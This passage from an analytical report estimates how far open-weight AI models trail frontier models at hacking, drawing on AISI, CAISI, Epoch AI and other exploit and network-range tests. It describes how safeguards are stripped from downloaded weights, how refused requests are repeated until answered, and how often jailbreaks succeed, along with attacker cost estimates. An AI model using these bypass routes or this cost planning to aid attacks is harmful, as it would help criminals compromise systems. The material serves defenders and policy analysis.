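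Counted this way, all six figures are between four and six months. Z.ai and Moonshot release a leading model every two or three months. A defender who wants a figure that holds until the next release should add those two or three months, for a total of six to nine months.

### The lag in general ability

People often quote how far open-weight models trail in general ability, but this is a poor substitute for measuring how far they trail in hacking. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the general lag at three months and the gap on its general index at 7 points. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, with a gap of 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The general lag therefore grew slightly over roughly the same period in which AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking.

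Raschka used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, to get his December 2026 count of 93 days, or about three months. He also measured how far behind several earlier models were on the day their weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1, 2026. These figures show no steady trend.

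Epoch AI and CAISI disagree on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other work. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months in hacking and four in general. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking but only with GPT-5.2 overall. That implies a lag of about four months in hacking and, because GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, about six months overall. Which lag is longer depends on the tests in each index. On a test of furniture assembly from photographs, for example, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.

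A model's lag in hacking can also differ widely from its general lag. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in Raschka's general comparison, yet NIST found it well short of the best closed models at writing exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general and 148 days behind on AISI's networks. The cut in hacking data that Constantin reported and the choice of tests could each explain some of the difference.

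*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using the same tests to compare models in every period because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era." A test that separated good models from poor ones in 2024 may be so easy by 2026 that nearly all models pass it. Open-weight models will then seem to have caught up, even if they are as far behind as ever on harder work.

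### How much capability the months represent

The frontier's advantage, 2^(L/D), depends on D, the number of months its time horizon takes to double. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024 in the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months.

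With D at 4.7, a four-month lag gives a factor of 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, and a seven-month lag gives about 2.8. If a frontier model can reliably do tasks that take an expert ten hours, an open-weight model four months behind can do tasks that take about five and a half hours, and one seven months behind can do tasks that take about three and a half.

The factor depends on which doubling time is right:

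| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Frontier's advantage at a lag of 4 months | At a lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | AISI's lowest figure when it leaves out one model | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |

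When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the trend. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months on its own tasks.

The task lengths are less certain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Some tasks that people finish quickly are hard for AI models, and vice versa.

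All the doubling times in the table predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Under the limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six. To measure a model's time horizon, AISI needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, so it could not tell how far above the trend these models were.

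Using its own index, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These figures allow a rough calculation of how far open models trailed in June 2026, when GLM-5.2 came out and matched Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, so if Opus 4.6 was on the trend, nine months of ordinary progress separated the two. At a doubling every 4.7 months, Mythos Preview's time horizon was nearly four times that of GLM-5.2, with a range of about two to nine times based on Epoch AI's interval.

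The calculation combines trends from two different sets of tests, so it gives only a rough estimate. But it shows that the factor of 1.8 was probably too low for GLM-5.2, although the four-month lag was correct.

### Which way the errors push

Evaluators put less work into open-weight models than a determined attacker would, which makes the measured lag too long. AISI did no special tuning in July. CAISI reported that a custom prompt from Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 10 percent. CAISI confirmed that it was running GLM-5.2 properly by reproducing results that Z.ai had published on two other tests, but the model might still have done better at hacking with instructions and tools designed for it.

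Evaluators will also overestimate the lag if they overlook the best open-weight model. AISI tested two open-weight models in July because they looked likely to be the strongest.

A token limit can make the lag look shorter or longer than it is. AISI found that recent frontier models benefit most from higher token limits, so a low limit makes the lag look too short. To check for this, it repeated the July comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models matched the same closed models as before. An open-weight model that needs more tokens for the same work would run out sooner and seem further behind than it is. Attackers don't have to follow an evaluator's limit, and they can make more attempts for the same money with open-weight models, which cost less per token.

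An attacker's token budget may matter more than the lag. When Lyptus Research raised the limit from two million to ten million tokens on tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress at a doubling every 5.7 months, though part of it may come from giving the model a second try. If open-weight models benefit to a similar degree, which Lyptus Research's figures do not show, an attacker willing to pay for five times as many tokens could make up for the whole lag.

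CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards (filters and classifiers) turned off. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, which is what the formula for the assumed minimum requires. But the public gets closed models with the filters on, so CAISI's scores overstate how much more hacking help people can get from a closed model than from one they download. CAISI did not remove the refusals trained into each model. An attacker can remove them from GLM-5.2, so any task it refused would have lowered its score and increased the measured lag, but CAISI saw no refusals when it checked ten exploit tasks.

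With only a few tests, the measured lag can depend on which test is used. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test in which a model reproduces known flaws from a description, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but did worse than Western models on other security tests. Anyone who measured the lag with CyberGym alone would find none. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already score about as high as its flawed questions allow. Strong and very strong models therefore get nearly the same score, which makes the lag look shorter than it is.

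Open-weight developers may also have trained on questions from public tests, deliberately or not, which could make the lag look shorter than it is. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI keeps private. Closed developers can train on public questions too, so the lag is underestimated only if open-weight developers gain more from doing so.

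Almost all the tests measure how well models exploit known flaws, and Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated test for finding new ones in source code. Open models could trail by less than four months at finding flaws. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for it, but an attacker can run a cheap model over many files at once.

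These lags all exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models may trail the first model to reach a given level by longer than the published figures. This doesn't affect the assumed minimum, since attackers gain nothing from a private model they can't access. It does matter to a developer that wants to know how much more a thief could do with its newest weights than with a free download. Only the developer can measure this, by giving its unreleased model and the best open-weight model the same tasks.

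## Exploit writing and long network attacks

The lag differs from one hacking skill to another. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on exploit writing and on a long network attack, and it did much worse than the leading American models on both. In October, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model about a month newer than Kimi K3, had produced working attacks on six successive versions of the Firefox browser. These findings are compatible because AISI and CAISI compared an open-weight model with the frontier, while Epoch AI checked whether one was good enough for a particular attack.

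### Scoring exploits by how far they get

Many tests of hacking ability count an exploit as successful if it crashes the target, so they cannot show where models get stuck after that. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) argues that the hard part comes after the crash, when the attacker has to turn it into control of the program.

ExploitBench introduces a test of the same name, which contains 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. At the lowest level, the model only gets V8 to run the flawed code. At the next levels, it causes a crash, then gains the ability to read and change memory that should be out of reach. At the highest level, it can run any code on the target, which security specialists call arbitrary code execution. Google had already fixed all 41 flaws, but as Epoch AI explains, the model attacks ordinary release versions of V8 with their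 built-in protections switched on.

A model's score is the average share of these capabilities that it gains across the 41 tasks, so it can earn a respectable score without completing an exploit. According to its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai gave the model up to 300 rounds of action and response per task and credited it with anything it achieved in any of three runs.

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The leading American models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. Their average score was 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap was widest at arbitrary code execution, the top level and the one that matters most to an attacker.

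Kimi K3 might sometimes be able to write a complete exploit despite scoring zero out of 41, because a model that succeeded on each task 7 percent of the time would still fail all 41 about once in twenty tests. No one can convert the result into a lag in months, because AISI and CAISI averaged several American models without naming them. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, reported in May that GPT-5.5 had achieved full code execution on two of the flaws. On that measure, Kimi K3 in July was behind a closed model from April, but the difference between zero and two could be luck.

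noze.it's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* reports that only 36 to 83 percent of the capabilities gained on ExploitBench, depending on the model, came through the flaw that the test intended. ExploitBench is therefore a weaker guide to whether a model can exploit one specific flaw than its design suggests. The other successes would still be useful to an attacker who wants to get in by any route.

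Results for newer open-weight models come mostly from their developers. In Z.ai's own tests in August, GLM-5.3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. On the larger ExploitGym test, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks (about 12 percent) with a two-hour time limit, according to noze.it.

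Moonshot did the opposite with Kimi K3.1 Pro and tried to reduce the model's ability to write working exploits (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Two Chinese developers thus pushed the same skill in opposite directions within about three months. How far open-weight models trail in exploit writing depends partly on such choices, and may be a poor guide to how far they trail in other kinds of hacking.

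### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model being tested starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes how the model explores the network, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine, compromises the system that builds the company's software and then copies out data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has completed more than half of the steps but less than half of the work.

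Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version had finished six out of ten runs by mid-May. GPT-5.5 finished three out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Results in AISI's tests were still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens would probably do better.

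In July, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking in June:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Runs finished | None | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

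Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average step reached is more informative because every run contributes to it. By that measure, Kimi K3 was well ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the closed models.

In AISI's earlier tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by almost seven months on this range, compared with four months on short tasks. The difference was even larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months old and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

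AISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

### Small errors over a long attack

Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for hacking ability, suggest that GLM-5.2's main weakness was following a plan through a long attack. Irregular used three sets of tests: Atomic Tasks, which are short technical problems; CyScenarioBench, which consists of multi-stage attacks; and FrontierCyber, in which the model looks for unknown flaws in real software and systems. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rates the model's technical depth on short problems as comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GLM-5.2 solved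 nothing in CyScenarioBench, where those three closed models did better. It often explored the target and completed an early stage of the attack, then failed to complete the rest.

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge in Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it kept track of the attack, read tool output correctly and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. At the end of 2025, every model with a public result on CyScenarioBench had scored zero. Closed models solved their first challenges in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within a few months. It made some progress on FrontierCyber but solved none of its challenges.

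A little arithmetic shows why reliability matters so much in a long attack. If an attack has n steps and the model gets through each with probability q, it completes the whole attack with probability

p = qⁿ

A model needs a per-step success rate (q) of about 93 percent to complete a 32-step attack one time in ten, and about 98.4 percent to complete it six times in ten. A difference of about five percentage points per step therefore makes one model six times as likely to finish. On a task with only two or three steps, the same two models would look nearly equal.

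The steps of The Last Ones are not equally hard. If Kimi K3 had a 93 percent chance of completing every step, its runs would have ended around step 12 on average. They ended around step 17, so it must have been more than 93 percent reliable on the early steps and less reliable on later ones.

Lags measured on short tasks can therefore understate the lag on long attacks. A human operator can make up some of the difference by stepping in when the model gets stuck, but AISI and Irregular tested models without this help. An experienced criminal who knows how to get past step 11 could use GLM-5.2 for the first ten steps and then take over.

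### Exploits from published fixes

Epoch AI's Firefox study started from security fixes that were already public. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes source code changes before it ships the version that contains them. Security specialists call the time between publication and the new version reaching users the patch gap. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, so an attacker first has to work out which changes repair a security flaw.

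In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and their colleagues at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3. For each version of Firefox, they gave the model a few simple tools and only the information public on the day the version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and let it work without help for up to 48 hours. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the visitor opened the page.

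GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing. An attacker could use the same method to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a user logged in, and then use some of the victim's accounts.

The $1,000 excludes the cost of preparing the experiment. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. On RAND's scale, $1,000 is the whole budget of an amateur operation (OC1) and a tenth of a lone professional's (OC2). An attacker who had to repeat all of Epoch AI's preparation would need a budget closer to that of a criminal syndicate (OC3). Some of the money went on research that an attacker could skip, so the actual cost to an attacker is probably between $1,000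 and $100,000. That cost would fall quickly if one group built the tools and sold them to others.

The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in a similar way, but failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Based on Moonshot's early results, they thought that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due a few days later, might be stronger at this kind of work than its Chinese rival, GLM-5.3. If so, Moonshot's cuts did not push its model below GLM-5.3's level.

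Anthropic had published a related study of closed models in June, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). The study gave several Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system. Each model had three attempts at each patched flaw, with its safeguards off. It first had to trigger the flaw and cause a crash, then turn the crash into a full exploit.

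| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox crashes, from 18 patches | 14 | 11 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows crashes, from 21 patches | 18 | 15 |
| Windows exploits that gave full control | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 performed similarly at causing crashes but very differently at completing exploits, much as Kimi K3 and the American models did on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. In a further test with 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, it caused a crash every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

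Mythos Preview produced its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, even though the model had to work from the compiled program because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Human attackers have usually been much slower. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

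The two studies cannot show whether GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview because their tests differed. Anthropic told its models which change to examine and tested them against Firefox's JavaScript engine alone. GLM-5.3 had a harder task because it had to pick out the useful fixes itself and defeat the whole browser. But it needed only one successful attack on each version and could choose which flaws to use, while Anthropic counted how many of the flaws each model could exploit.

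### Relative lag and absolute thresholds

Choosing the flaw gives a weaker model a large advantage. In Anthropic's study, Opus 4.8 exploited 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 8, or 11 and 44 percent. If a model can exploit each flaw with probability p, and an attacker can try it on n flaws, the chance of at least one working exploit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Flaws the attacker can try | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
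|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 44% |
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 15 | 83% | Over 99% |

Mythos Preview is four times as likely as the weaker model to succeed when each has one flaw to try, but only about 1.2 times as likely when each has 15. Firefox 148 alone contained fixes for 15 of the 18 flaws in the study. The calculation assumes that success with each flaw is independent of success with the others. But a model may fail on several flaws because it hasn't mastered the same exploit technique, so the weaker model would gain less from extra attempts than the table shows.

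To put this in general terms, let T be the hacking ability that a particular attack requires. An open-weight model is good enough for the attack when

O(t) ≥ T

where O(t), as before, is the ability of the best open-weight model at date t. The frontier F(t) does not appear in this condition. If closed models pass T in April and the lag is five months, open-weight models pass it in September, and from then on the attack is within reach of anyone who can run one. Closed models may later pull much further ahead without making that attack any harder.

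The Last Ones range gives a rough example of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 have both finished it, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, less than four months after selected defenders first got Mythos Preview. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading closed models in the average number of steps completed. A defender whose network resembles the range should give more weight to Kimi K3 having finished it than to its lower average.

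An attacker has little reason to use a frontier model for work that an older open-weight model can do reliably, because the frontier model costs more and its use may be monitored. On short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks for which Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use advertised prices, so actual costs may vary.

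The lag matters for attacks whose threshold lies between O(t) and F(t). These may include attacks on hard targets such as Chrome and campaigns that need many exploits at once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and turned 948 of them into working exploits that raised an attacker's privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). No open-weight model has shown anything on that scale. Reliability can also be part of the threshold, since an attacker who gets only one chance needs a model that succeeds most of the time.

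Defenders can raise T. All of GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied on a second flaw that nobody had made public. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Attacks that GLM-5.3 could complete before the fix may now require a better model.

For an AI developer, what matters is how capable an attacker must be to breach its own systems. Stealing one employee's login may take only a single browser exploit, and GLM-5.3 could supply one for Firefox. Copying a model's weights out of an isolated network takes a long series of further steps, and neither an exploit score nor the number of months by which open-weight models lag shows how capable an attacker must be to complete them.

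### Networks without defenders

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a real network because they have no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. The designers of The Last Ones also planted a route from start to finish. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge these limits and conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

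Those conditions especially overstate the real-world ability of a model that succeeds once in ten attempts. On the range, a failed run costs only the tokens, and AISI resets the network for the next one. In a real company, the first failure may alert someone who then blocks the route. A criminal could avoid this problem by trying the model once on each of a hundred weakly defended companies, and might expect about ten successes if all of them resembled the range. An attacker targeting one well-defended company could expect about nine failures for each success, and those failures could ruin the operation.

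The lack of alarms in The Last Ones could also hide part of the open-weight models' lag. A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually make less noise that defenders could detect, so the closed models' greater reliability might be a larger advantage on a network with active defenders. The Last Ones can't measure this effect because it doesn't penalize either kind of model for noise.

AISI notes that the three newer ranges on which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 have stronger security measures. Weak security in The Last Ones therefore cannot fully explain why open-weight models do well on ranges.

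AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, removes another objection because it has no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both closed OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete the range, so at the end of 2026 frontier models had broken into a better-secured network with no planted route, but open-weight models had not.

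Zero Energy still had no security team watching, and Thesis9 adds that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI has shown that frontier models can get through stronger controls on their own, but it has not shown that they can do so while people are trying to stop them.

The objection is weaker for the exploit tests. ExploitBench uses normal versions of V8 with the protections that Chrome's users rely on, and GLM-5.3 had to exploit the same versions of Firefox that people were running in September and October. An attack that runs when someone opens a web page also gives a security team little time to react. The team would have a better chance of catching the attacker afterwards, when the stolen password or cookie was used on an unfamiliar machine.

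## Running an open model without its safeguards

AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI measured what open-weight models can do when they don't refuse requests. An attacker also needs a model that won't refuse, a machine to run it on and the skill to act on its output. The argument for an assumed minimum therefore assumes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that a capable attacker can put the model to use. The evidence for the first premise is very strong. The evidence for the second is good on cost but much weaker on what criminals have actually done.

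### Why the safeguards don't survive a download

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the screening or monitoring, and Z.ai cannot ban that person because a private copy needs no account. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. That restriction ended on August 28, when the company published the weights.

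The download includes the model's trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can undo them. Training a model to refuse adjusts the weights so that some requests lead to a refusal instead of an answer, without erasing its knowledge of hacking. Reversing that adjustment takes far less computing than the original training, because the model already has the ability and only its response has to change. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. A developer that wants a lasting safeguard has to keep hacking knowledge out of the model from the start, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

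An attacker may not have to remove the safeguards themselves. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. By November 11, a week after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one user was advertising an unrestricted version. Hugging Face had taken down a version of GLM-5.3 that the same user marketed for offensive hacking, but other versions remained. The user claims that one of them still refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests. When Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's restrictions for its own tests, the model complied with every harmful request. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone goes a step further. The ready-made versions therefore matter most for people who lack the skill to make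 their own.

Someone running a private copy can also repeat a request the model refuses. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, mainly those in reverse engineering, and AISI got past the refusals by repeating the task a few times. If a model refused at random four times out of five, ten attempts would produce at least one answer about 89 percent of the time. The developer of a closed model can detect such repeated requests and close the account.

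### What the models refuse as released

Many attackers would not need to remove a model's safeguards, because it refuses only some of the help they want. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried thirty public jailbreaks and used the one that worked best, but GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

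CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, and the model never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. An exploit that a security tester writes with permission can be identical to one that a criminal writes, so a model whose refusals depend on the stated purpose will help anyone who leaves the purpose out. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only different wordings and never altered the weights.

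SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, got a similar result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

A larger test came out in November. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, took 430 vulnerable programs and made three separate requests about each one. The model had to find and explain a flaw, then build a proof of concept (a demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw), then write an exploit. That made 1,290 requests per model:

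| Open-weight model | Refusals out of 1,290 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 10 |

All ten of MiMo's refusals came from a filter run by the company that hosted it for the test, so a private copy would not have had them. The researchers counted exploits and the more dangerous proofs of concept as risky. With their safety training intact, the three models succeeded on 59 to 64 percent of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check automatically.

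Five of the seven closed models in the study refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. Only 28 of the closed models' 5,614 recorded refusals came from the models themselves. The rest came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would not have those filters. The study doesn't show how often the closed models would refuse on their own, because the filters usually acted first. With GPT-6 Astra, the filters immediately cut off 863 of the 865 refused requests.

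GLM-5.3 refuses some requests when the harm is obvious. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but the results from CAISI, SaferAI, and Saebo and colleagues are consistent with it.

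### Paying by the token

At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur tier (OC1) would pay for 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did poorly on AISI's main range, and extra runs won't help if a model cannot get past a certain step at all. They help more with tasks that a model completes occasionally.

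The newer models are also cheap. Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site, reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Epoch AI had spent about $100,000 on the full model without managing to attack Chrome. The results may differ because Epoch AI's model had to work from security fixes that had not yet reached users, while Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on known browser flaws, where it produced a working exploit in 12 percent of attempts.

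An attacker who pays a hosting company by the token gives up some privacy, because the company receives every request. It can keep records, install a filter like the one that stopped MiMo, or close the account. If it does, the attacker can move to a less careful host, which isn't possible with a closed model sold only by its developer and a few partners. To keep requests entirely private, the attacker has to control the machine that runs the model.

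### The machines

The main obstacle to running a large model is memory. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular, and CAISI ran a version that uses one byte for each, so the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes. CAISI rented cloud servers with Nvidia's H200 and newer processors. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least six. A server usually has eight, which leaves room for the text the model is working on.

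*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters and a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about nine times larger. The table assumes one byte per parameter and a rent of $3 an hour for each H200. The rent is illustrative because prices vary with the supplier and contract length.

| Model | Memory for the weights | H200 processors | Rent per hour | Time that $10,000 buys |
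|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 GB | 4 | $12 | 35 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 750 GB | 8 | $24 | 17 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3,000 GB | 24 | $72 | 6 days |

At these prices, an amateur's entire $1,000 budget would pay for three and a half days of GLM-5.3 Flash. Most amateurs would do better to pay by the token. A lone professional (OC2, up to $10,000 and several weeks) could rent a private copy of GLM-5.3 Flash for the whole operation, or GLM-5.2 for part of it, but would have little money left for anything else. A criminal syndicate (OC3, up to $1 million) could run Kimi K3.1 Pro for three months for about $155,000, around a sixth of its budget. The two state tiers could buy the machines instead of renting them.

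Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter halves the memory the attacker needs but lowers the model's quality somewhat. Setting up the server takes ordinary technical skill. Four days after GLM-5.2 came out, SCRP (2026), a computing service for economists at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, announced that its users could chat with the model.

The minimum capability to assume is lower for an attacker working from a home computer than for one who rents a server, because the home computer has to run a weaker model. Zhang cites an August 2025 finding by Epoch AI that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. That finding concerned general ability, and the lag for hacking may differ. If the lag for hacking were a full year and the frontier time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, the best closed models would have a time horizon almost six times (2^(12/4.7)) that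 of a model on a home computer. With a lag of five months, which is roughly the lag for the best open-weight models on rented servers, the factor would be about two.

A newer experiment suggests the delay can be short for at least one kind of work. The security company SRLabs ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, on a Mac laptop and had it look for flaws in a financial app and a voting app. The model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, which keeps it fast. It reported about as many findings as GLM-5 and Opus 4.6, including some new ones. But the number of findings is a poor measure of their severity, and SRLabs did not ask the laptop model to break into a network. The model also needed the right software around it to get this result.

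### Better software and further training

Evaluators mostly test an open-weight model as its developer released it, with a standard set of tools, but an attacker can change both the model and the tools. In Iozzo's tests, a good harness closed most of the gap with Opus in finding flaws, and others have since found similar effects.

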